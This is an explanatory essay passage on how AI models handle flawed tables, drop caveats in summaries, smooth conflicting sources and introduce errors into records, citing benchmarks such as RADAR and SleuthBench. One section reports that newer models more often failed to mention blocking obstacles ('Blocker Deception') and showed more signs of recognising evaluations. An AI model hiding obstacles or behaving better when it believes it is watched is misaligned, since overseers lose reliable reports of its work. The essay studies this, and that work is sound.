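A stale entry can look correct, but many other faults are visible in the data, such as a blank cell or two columns that contradict each other. A model that writes a report from a flawed table has to notice the fault, decide what to do about it and tell the reader. In the chain formula, a correct repair counts towards r, and a warning to the reader counts towards f.

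Suppose a hospital's extract lists 1,000 follow-up appointments. Patients attended 720 and missed 180, and nobody recorded the outcome of the other 100. An analyst who drops the blank rows gets a missed rate of 20% (180 of 900). Counting the blanks as attended gives 18%, and counting them as missed gives 28%. The highest figure may be the closest to the truth, since a receptionist has less reason to open the record when the patient doesn't arrive. Any of the three would look normal in a report, and a manager couldn't tell that the choice mattered unless the report mentioned the 100 blanks.

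### The RADAR benchmark

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested how well models handle faults like these. (The paper is unrelated to the error-handling software of the same name in *Fail Loudly*.) Twelve data-science experts chose public tables from fields such as health, education and business, cleaned them where necessary, and wrote questions that each had one definite answer. This gave 53 tasks based on 27 tables. Programs then added one kind of fault at a time to no more than 10% of the rows, always where it would make a straightforward calculation wrong. Varying the kind of fault and the size of the table produced 2,980 test instances.

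Scoring answers is difficult because a faulty table may no longer contain the correct data. Gu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches the calculation on a repaired version of the table. One of their examples lists three taxi rides with fares of $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75 for 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles. The mean of the three per-mile rates is $3.55. They then deliberately replace the third fare with −1.00, and a program that includes this value in its calculation gets $2.13. The original fare can't be recovered from the rest of the table, so the proper repair is to drop the ride, which gives a mean of $3.27.

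A model that answers $3.27 has handled the fault correctly, but its answer is still 28 cents below the true average because the ride it had to exclude was the most expensive per mile. A good report would add that one ride in three had no usable fare, but the benchmark scores only the numerical answer.

The models received the whole table in the prompt and, in the more successful of two set-ups, could also run Python code on it. These are three models' scores with code on a standard subset of 313 instances, as percentages of correct answers:

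| State of the table | Example | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 100 | 98.1 | 84.9 |
| Missing data | A blank cell | 50.9 | 37.7 | 73.6 |
| Bad value | A placeholder such as 9999 | 54.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Outlier | A resting heart rate of 220 | 83.3 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" in one row, "22 pounds" in another | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride that ends before it starts | 41.1 | 30.4 | 44.6 |

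The scores date from June 2025, and developers have since replaced all three models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables but averaged about 62% across the five kinds of fault. Its score fell most, by 59 points, when cells contradicted each other.

A model's skill at calculation was a poor guide to how well it handled flawed data. GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on clean tables but trailed it by 36 when data were missing. An organisation that compared the two only on clean tables would have picked GPT-4.1, which did worse on most kinds of flawed data.

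Code helped most when the right repair was to drop a row. On those questions, o4-mini scored 68%, compared with 45% when it had to calculate a replacement value from other cells, such as a missing body mass index from height and weight. Gu and colleagues saw models apply standard routines, such as dropping every row with a blank, without identifying what was wrong. This works when dropping rows is the expected repair. In the hospital example, it would produce the 20% figure whether or not the blanks meant anything.

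In some ways the test was easier than real work. The prompt listed all five kinds of fault and told the models to watch for them. A careful reader could also find every fault from the table alone, so the test left out most stale entries and missing records. The five kinds did not include duplicates, the fault in Wellington's staff count.

The tables were also small, with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the standard subset. Government tables can be much larger. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) collected 178 datasets, averaging about 210,000 rows, from official open-data sites, and even the best models they tested had low accuracy. But they discarded questions on which four models agreed and did not plant faults in the data, so their study is better evidence about hard questions than about bad data.

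### Noticing the faulty rows

A wrong answer in RADAR could mean that the model missed the fault or that it noticed the fault and handled it badly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Human reviewers checked 154 RADAR instances and identified the "critical" rows, those with an error that could change the answer.

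In the taxi example, the third ride is critical to a question about fares. The second ride's drop-off time of 99:99 is just as wrong, but it would matter only to a question about journey times. GAO's auditors similarly judge data by the finding it has to support.

Zhang and colleagues asked three models to list the critical rows in 60 of these instances, then moved those rows around and asked again. Row order should make no difference, since the average fare is the same whichever ride comes first. GPT-5 Mini named all the critical rows in 43.9% of the layouts when they formed a block near the top of the table, and in 60.6% when the block was near the bottom. For Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5, the difference was just under 12 percentage points. Spreading the critical rows out lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points.

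This measure is strict, because missing a single critical row counts as failure. A follow-up test used tables in which the researchers had blanked three relevant cells. A smaller model, Qwen-Turbo, named all the affected rows in 80.5% of layouts when those rows were close together and in 48.0% when they were far apart. The average share of affected rows it found fell much less, from 82% to 74%, so it often found some of the blanks and missed others. If a report based on such a check mentions two blank cells, readers may wrongly assume that somebody has checked the rest of the data.

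The spacing result matters for institutional data because related errors are often far apart. In a staff list sorted by job title, two entries for the same team leader might be separated by hundreds of rows. Sorting by employee number would put them next to each other, and a short program could also find them by searching for repeated numbers.

In the experiment, position and spacing made less difference when the models could run Python, and the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with the data) included zero for all three models. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen Plus still found every critical row in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the layouts. MiniMax-M2.5 did worse, partly because 207 of its 900 responses in the position test were invalid.

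### Deciding what to do about them

For their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models each of the 154 tables in three versions. One was the original. In another, a marker identified every critical cell as an error, and the instructions told the model to correct the value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to exclude the row. In the third, the reviewers' repairs were already in place. The models' accuracy with code was as follows:

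| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors in the tables raised the models' accuracy by 8 to 11 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Giving them repaired tables raised it by a further 39.0 to 59.1 points. The models could do the arithmetic almost perfectly, and most of their remaining difficulty was in handling errors that had already been marked.

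The set-up may account for part of that gap. The markers turned numbers into text, which can cause errors in a program that expects numbers. A model could also lose points by choosing a defensible repair that differed from the reviewers'. Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this by designing tasks with one objectively correct repair. Real records don't always have one, as the hospital's blanks show, so choosing a repair is probably harder outside the benchmark.

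The result suggests that the common plan of having software flag suspicious rows before a model writes the report may achieve little if the flags are all the model gets. Somebody still has to decide what each flagged value should be, and the answer may not be in the table. A clerk can call the clinic and ask what happened to the 100 patients.

Zhang and colleagues built a workflow to address both difficulties. The model inspects five shuffled copies of the table separately, and a program merges all the suspect rows into one list. The model then checks the list against the original table, following detailed instructions on when to correct a value, drop a row or leave it alone. On all 313 instances, the workflow raised the accuracy of five models by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points compared with code alone. The most accurate, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, went from 59.7% to 67.7%. The smallest gain, for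 GPT-5 Mini, could be due to chance.

One drawback was a large number of false alarms. In ten of the 13 reviewed tables that had no critical rows, Qwen Plus flagged at least one row. Compared with more general instructions, the detailed repair instructions corrected 47 of Qwen Plus's answers but spoiled 27 that had been right. The chain formula has no term for a repair that introduces a new error, so it would overstate the benefit of a model that repairs too readily. In the full workflow, Qwen Plus found every critical row in 111 tables but still gave a wrong answer for 39 of them.

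### Performance with and without a request

None of those five models was among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones do well when asked about data quality. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,000-row versions of six public datasets with patterns planted in them. The models could analyse the tables in Python, and they answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly.

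The questions contained substantial hints, though. One stated that some rows had unusual values and gave the number of such rows. Another named a column and asked which label in it stood for missing data. Even the vaguest, which asked whether any labels in a named column needed attention, showed the model where to look. Because the researchers had planted a problem for each of these questions, a model that always treated the data as flawed would not have lost points for it. The 83.8% therefore measures how well a model finds problems when asked to look for them, as Litvak's scores for planted errors in psychology papers did.

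Data-quality scores varied little between models, from 77.6% to 86.8%, whereas scores on questions about how one column influences another ranged from 18.8% to 71.9%. Jia and colleagues also gave the models ready-made statistics, including reports on missing values and outliers. These greatly improved the answers about influence but left the data-quality score almost unchanged, at 84.0%.

Optimists might take results like these to mean that better models will solve the problem of flawed data. Whether they will depends on how often somebody asks. If users request a data check for a share q of reports, a model notices a given fault with probability

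qa + (1 − q)u

where a is its chance of noticing the fault when asked and u its chance when not asked. Take a = 0.84, close to the SleuthBench score, and suppose that u = 0.4 and q = 0.1. The model then notices about 44% of faults. Perfect detection on request would raise this only to 46%, while requesting a check every time would raise it to 84%. A better model therefore helps much only if u rises along with a.

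RADAR provides indirect evidence about u, because its prompt gave a general warning without identifying a particular fault. On RADAR, progress has not reached every model. None of the five models that Zhang and colleagues ran with code alone in August and September 2026 matched o4-mini's 2025 score of about 68%, averaged over clean and faulty tables. The comparison is rough, because o4-mini ran at a high reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its reasoning switched off. The strongest current models may do far better than either. But an organisation that produces thousands of routine reports has a reason to choose a cheap model on a fast setting, so the 2026 scores are the relevant ones for it.

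One comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study comes closer to isolating the effect of asking a model to look for faults. Qwen Plus answered all 313 questions twice with the same repair instructions, once with a list of suspect rows from its own five earlier inspections and once without it. The list raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 64.9%. This suggests that Qwen Plus could detect more faults than it did while also answering a question. The inspections also gave it five extra passes over the data, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

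### Telling the reader

A model can detect a fault and still leave it out of the report. If a model detects 80% of faults and correctly repairs 65% of those, roughly as Qwen Plus did in the full workflow, it repairs 52% of all faults (r = 0.52). It detects but mishandles another 28% and misses the remaining 20%.

If the report mentions every fault that the model noticed, f is 0.28 divided by 0.48, or about 0.58. If it mentions only one in ten, f is about 0.06. With s at 0.3 and c at 0.25, as in the original example, 4.5% of figures reach a decision with an unnoticed error in the first case and 10.2% in the second. Mentioning every noticed fault instead of one in ten therefore cuts the share by more than half, even if the model gets no better at noticing or repairing faults. Both shares would be higher in real records, because some faults leave no trace for the model to notice.

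RADAR, SleuthBench and the experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not measure whether models tell readers how they handled flawed data. In RADAR's set-up with code, the models had to write out their reasoning at each step, so their working notes may well mention dropped rows, but the command that ended the task accepted only an answer. SleuthBench's instructions required the answer with "no extra text", which ruled out the explanation a report would need.

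Evidence from a related situation, in which an obstacle such as a missing file blocks a model's work, is not reassuring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, failed to mention such obstacles more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

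A missing file resembles the clinic that sent no data for March, because a model can finish the job with whatever it has and produce a result that looks complete. A newer model did worse here, which is evidence against the idea that models automatically become more open about problems as they become more capable. It is weaker evidence about flawed tables, because a model that cannot open a file has failed at something the user wanted, while dropping 100 blank rows can pass for ordinary cleaning. The model may therefore be less likely to actively hide the dropped rows, but also less likely to mention them.

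Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model reports obstacles more readily when it recognises a test, the omission rate measured in tests will be lower than the rate in use.

Instructions seem to help. OpenAI added some to Codex, its coding agent, and they substantially reduced the omissions. An organisation could similarly tell a model to list every row that it dropped or filled in, and to give the result under the main alternatives. For the hospital, the model could report in one sentence that the outcome was blank for 100 of 1,000 appointments, and that the missed rate is 20% without them but could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. The range is simple to calculate once somebody asks for it, but another model could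 still drop the sentence when summarising the report.

The model's list would need checking too. In the five-inspection workflow, on average more than a quarter of the rows Qwen Plus flagged were not critical. If half a page of a report warns about harmless rows, readers may skip the warning that matters. Asking how much each suspect row changes the result would help sort them. For example, a wrong drop-off time has no effect on the average fare.

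Researchers could use RADAR's tables to test disclosure directly. They could ask models for a one-page report instead of a number, then count how often the text mentions the planted fault and what the model did with the affected rows. The clean tables would show how often a model warns of problems that do not exist. If human analysts wrote reports from the same tables, researchers could compare f between models and people.

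## How caveats and details drop out of AI summaries

A report that warns readers about blank rows can still lose the warning when somebody asks a model for a shorter version. Suppose a hospital manager receives this note:

> In March we surveyed patients at our six clinics about missed follow-up appointments. Of the 200 who replied, 50 reported missing one because the letter came late. Two clinics had returned no forms when we did the count.

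A model might condense it to two sentences:

> In March, the hospital surveyed patients at its six clinics and received 200 replies. A quarter of patients missed a follow-up appointment because the letter came late.

Every number in the summary is correct, since 50 is a quarter of 200, so someone who checked only the figures against the note would find nothing wrong. But the summary applies the result to patients in general instead of those who replied, and it presents what they reported as fact. It also doesn't mention that two clinics had no forms, so a reader will assume that the replies came from all six. If the hospital has 12,000 patients, the manager might conclude that late letters made 3,000 of them miss an appointment. The survey can't support that, because patients who were annoyed about a letter may have been more likely to reply.

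### How often models widen a claim

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for a related fault in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. A conclusion counted as "generalised" if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or a word like "many", put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. These are examples of each change:

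| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific result to general claim | Patients on aspirin had a higher rate of blood clots within 90 days of surgery than those on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
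| Finding to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |

Some originals already contained such claims, so the main measure was how many more the summaries contained. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45 percentage points. Six models summarised these abstracts both with a simple request and with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

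| Model | Excess with simple request (points) | Excess when told to avoid inaccuracies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of something more after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the instruction. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3 generalised in 89 summaries out of 100. Newer models tended to do worse, although ChatGPT-4.5, OpenAI's newest, had an excess of 21 points, which was smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's.

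The study also compared the models with experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, who had summarised the same 100 medical articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The share of summaries with such a conclusion differs by a smaller factor than the odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have.

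The comparison did not measure what readers noticed, so it does not test whether fluent writing hides errors. The experts were also writing for other specialists. A hurried analyst or reporter may summarize no more carefully than a model, as when RNZ reported Deloitte's estimate of contract coverage in Wellington without saying it was an estimate.

The definitions also omit much of what matters in institutional reports. The summary of the hospital survey would have passed, because "a quarter of patients missed" includes a quantity and stays in the past tense. The scoring also doesn't penalise a model for leaving out the two clinics.

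### What a summary may reasonably leave out

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that some of these changes are a normal part of summarising. Abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper, and scientists generalise far more freely in discussion sections. Readers want a summary to explain what the findings mean. Grawitch accepts that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but points out that the scoring cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

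This is a fair criticism of the tense rule in particular, because most readers who learn that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats in a trial will infer that it generally does not. Peters says in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning. In one such example from the study, researchers had concluded from a trial that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although their conclusion included no claim about safety.

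GAO judges data errors by whether a reasonable person who knew about them would doubt the finding, and the same test works for omissions. A summary of the hospital's survey can leave out the month, but it has to mention the two missing clinics, because they make up a third of the clinics and might have given a different answer. The objection is also weaker for institutional reports than for science, since a manager usually wants to know what happened in one organisation, and a general truth about patients doesn't help much with that.

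### Tests on newer models

All ten of those models are now out of date. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the study itself as the text, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch used only one paper and calls the test anecdotal.

Larger tests from 2026 show that the problem has persisted, though it is less one-sided than the earlier results suggest. For *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences that expressed varying degrees of certainty. Some were scientific findings, which the models paraphrased or turned into news. Others came from radiology reports, which they paraphrased or simplified for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with the original, without labels showing which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty. These are the results for three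 of the larger models, as percentages of sentences:

| Model | News: certainty changed | News: certainty raised | Radiology paraphrase: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrase: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

When rewriting scientific findings as news, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it. With radiology sentences, all three models mostly raised it. Journalists changed the certainty in 23.9% of their versions of the scientific findings, a much lower rate than any model's, but they were not following the same instructions and may have had more information. The rates are approximate. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical annotator's were, but the annotators often disagreed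 with one another.

The rates were lower for whole documents. Five smaller or older models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. These figures cover only statements with a counterpart in the new text, so they would not include a note that was dropped. Institutional reports are probably more like radiology reports than abstracts, since they describe particular cases that a model learned nothing about in training. In such reports, dropping a sentence may be a greater danger than making one sound more certain.

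A language model can change a claim even when asked only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit student essays written before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages. Claude Haiku, asked only for grammar edits, removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

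A summary may also keep a source's formal hedges and lose the informal ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos contained fewer conversational expressions of doubt than the transcripts, but slightly more formal ones. An analyst worried about the March data is likely to write "not sure about March" in an email, and a summary could drop that remark and still sound cautious.

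Models did better in a test with narrower questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no fabrications or distortions in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer. Smaller models made a few such errors. But some of the questions were about methods and the strength of the evidence, while a model writing a summary has to decide for itself whether the strength of the evidence is worth mentioning. Models also did much better with flawed tables when a question pointed to the problem.

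### Causes and instructions

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why AI summaries drop caveats and details, but have not settled on one. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident answers. Models may also have learned the habits of science journalism. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds that models may interpret an unquantified claim more broadly than its author intended and summarize it accordingly. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept, and found no meaningful correlation between the two.

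Instructions help if they are specific. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and leave the level of certainty unchanged. This reduced the share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases. The remaining changes lowered certainty about as often as they raised it.

Evidence conflicts on the effect of a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at zero, the least random setting, and recommended it for important work. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at zero, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies measured different things in different models, so an organisation would have to test the setting on its own reports.

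### Disagreement between sources

Institutional sources often contradict each other. If payroll lists 1,800 employees and the personnel register lists 1,730, a good report gives both numbers. If a report gives only 1,800, checking that number against payroll won't reveal the discrepancy.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this kind of fault "smoothing". A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several sources that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. The researchers tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main claim, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the claim from 1 (not smoothed) to 5.

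On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores may penalise claims that a careful human would also have made, because an agent told to find objections will usually find some. This is less likely to explain the gap between systems, since all of them faced the same procedure. One likely cause is that a system may not read what it cites. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

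In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions and asked for three-paragraph reports. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, some pages supported and others contradicted 51% of the claims, but the claims had no qualification that covered both. Asking the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share only to 50%, and detailed rules hardly lowered it further.

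The measure probably understates how useful the instructions were. If a report says that one source gives 1,800 employees and another gives 1,730, the measure counts each figure as a separate contested claim, even though a reader can see the disagreement. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive.

Pointing out particular conflicts to a model improved its accuracy more than general advice did. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right answer 84.9% of the time. Telling it to pay attention to the evidence raised this to 86.8%. Giving it a list of the conflicts behind its first answer instead, and having it try again, raised it to 89.0%. An organisation could do the same by comparing payroll with the personnel register and giving the model the differences before it writes anything.

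### Summaries of summaries

A figure may pass through several documents before it reaches a minister. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme version of this by having Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite a 195-word news story 100 times in succession. Each time, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In the story, a city planned to spend $4.7 million on its libraries, and a councillor warned that the cost was likely to increase, citing a parks project that went 40% over budget.

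Over 100 repetitions of this chain, an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived. The city's name always survived, and the cost usually did. Half of the hedges were gone after one rewrite. Someone reading the final version would probably learn what the libraries were supposed to cost, but not that a councillor expected them to cost more.

Other texts also lost disagreement. One described three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one of them remained. But the model did not always make claims stronger. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, through the chain, and all ten ended up moderately confident, which would be an improvement for an overconfident report.

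Nobody rewrites a report 100 times, and asking for the important parts invited cuts. The early losses matter most, since two-thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 rewrites. In the study by Belem and colleagues, scientific sentences also changed mainly in the first paraphrase, but radiology sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

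Suppose a clinic's figure goes through four rewrites on its way to a ministerial briefing, and each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping the figure and an 80% chance of keeping its caveat. The figure then reaches the briefing 92% of the time, and the caveat 41%. If flags in the original example for the chain formula also survive 41% of the time, f falls from 0.3 to about 0.12, and the share of figures used with an unnoticed error rises from 12.6% to 15.8%.

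Organisations that flag their errors carefully are hurt more when rewrites drop caveats. With f at 0.8, only 3.6% of figures would reach a decision with an unnoticed error, but after four such rewrites the share would be 12.1%, almost as high as in the original example. The calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, so if most caveats disappear in the first rewrite, it understates the damage from that rewrite.

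### AI text as the next report's source

Organisations also file AI-written text as a record, and the next report uses it as data. Belem and colleagues describe a radiology report that mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one possible explanation for what a scan showed. The model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report and presented COPD as the cause. If a hospital filed that paraphrase and a clerk coded the diagnosis from it, the patient would appear in the next count of COPD cases.

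By then, the lost caveat would have become a source error, which cannot be found by comparing the text with the register. Fabrications would become source errors in the same way, and they are easy to remove only while somebody still has the original source. In the chain formula, errors in this year's AI text can raise s for next year's reports.

Ontario has evidence of how such errors could enter medical records. Its government procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 AI note-takers, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. During the selection, each vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and submitted its system's notes, which medical professionals then assessed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reviewed their comments and found errors from all 20 systems:

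| Error | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two notes | 17 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

These are shares of systems, not notes. If the six systems in the last row are among the 17, 23 of the 40 notes lacked important mental-health details. Two scripted conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate for ordinary consultations, but they do show that the approval process did not screen out these faults.

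Accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points in that process, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points and had no minimum score for accuracy, so a system could have scored zero for the accuracy of its notes and still been approved. The approved systems scored an average of 12 out of 20. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the weighting was appropriate once its mandatory requirements were included, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

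The errors in the audit arose in testing and affected no real patients, and the auditor did not examine notes from actual practice. But the test may have shown the systems at their best. The vendors produced their test notes offline and had only to declare that they had not edited them, and the auditor pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times.

The tested versions were also probably more than a year old when the audit appeared, since the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025. That is old for this field, and current versions may make fewer mistakes, though only a new test could show whether they do.

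The most important reply is that clinicians review the notes. OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors use digital tools, had issued guidance on checking them by hand. A doctor who reads the note soon afterwards has a good chance of noticing a wrong drug. A missing remark about the patient's mood is harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, although Supply Ontario has agreed to look into requiring this in future purchases.

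Small changes in how carefully clinicians check notes can have a large effect on the records. Suppose note-takers enter the wrong drug in 50 of 1,000 notes. If clinicians correct 80% of these errors, 10 remain, and if they correct 60%, 20 remain. A later report on prescribing would count the remaining errors as real prescriptions. Missing details would bias a report towards undercounting. If 15% of patients discussed a mental-health problem and the notes left it out for a fifth of them, the report would put the share at 12%, and a manager might plan too few counselling appointments.

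## What rough human work reveals that polished text does not

Before a hospital reports how many patients missed appointments, an analyst has usually calculated the number in a spreadsheet, made notes beside it and emailed a colleague about it. Anyone who reads these working papers may notice problems that nobody has written up as a caveat.

### Cues in working papers

These constructed examples show what a reader might learn from such papers, and how each cue could also be harmless.

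| Cue | Example | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank cell | One clinic has no figure for March | The clinic sent no data | The clinic was closed |
| Marginal query | "180??" beside a total | The analyst doubted the number | The analyst checked it later and left the note in |
| Mismatched totals | The clinics add up to 174, but the total is 180 | Somebody updated one number and not the other | Six patients belong to no clinic |
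| Uneven detail | Five clinics have monthly figures and the sixth only a yearly one | The sixth figure is an estimate | The sixth clinic is tiny |
| Complaint | "North clinic's export is a mess again" | The source has a long-standing fault | The layout was awkward but the numbers were right |

In the chain formula, a query or a complaint is an informal flag, so it counts towards f. The other three cues raise c, because they help a reader decide where to look. Suppose a report contains 100 figures, ten of them wrong, and a manager has time to check 20. If the manager picks 20 at random, they will find two errors on average. If 20 figures look odd and six of those are wrong, checking them will find six errors. When a report presents all 100 figures in the same tidy form, the manager can't tell which ones to check first.

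Spreadsheet auditors offer some support for this. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets that five organisations were using. In their experience, an auditor can quickly recognise a spreadsheet that is likely to contain errors from signs such as a chaotic layout, numbers typed into formulas, and similar results calculated in slightly different ways. At one small consulting firm, all five spreadsheets were well designed and well documented, and the auditors found no errors in them. Powell and colleagues did not measure how well each sign predicts errors, so this is expert judgement rather than a tested result.

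### Why good prose used to mean something

Economists call a visible feature a signal if it helps people judge something they cannot see. A signal works only if it is harder to produce for those who lack the hidden quality. Clear prose used to meet this condition. An analyst who knew the data well could explain them in an afternoon, while one who had barely looked at them would have struggled or written something vague.

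Suppose half of all analysts check their data carefully, and that 80% of the careful ones write a clear report but only 30% of the careless ones do. A manager who receives a clear report can be 73% confident that its author was careful (0.8 divided by 1.1). After an unclear report, the figure is 22%. If 95% of both groups then hand in clear reports with a language model's help, a manager who receives one can be only 50% confident that its author was careful, the same as before reading it. Unclear reports, which used to be a warning, almost disappear.

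Something similar has happened in hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply in writing for short jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before language models, employers there would pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

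In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on work histories. Managers could adapt similarly by trusting analysts whose earlier figures proved accurate. They also usually know their analysts, so prose probably never mattered as much to them as it did to employers choosing between strangers.

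Good writing helped a manager judge whether an analyst had probably tried to find and report errors, but it did not show that the records were correct. A careful analyst who did not know that a register listed 40 patients twice would have written just as clearly about the wrong total.

### Complex writing and weak papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether writing still indicates quality in science. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, from three repositories spanning the natural and social sciences. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024.

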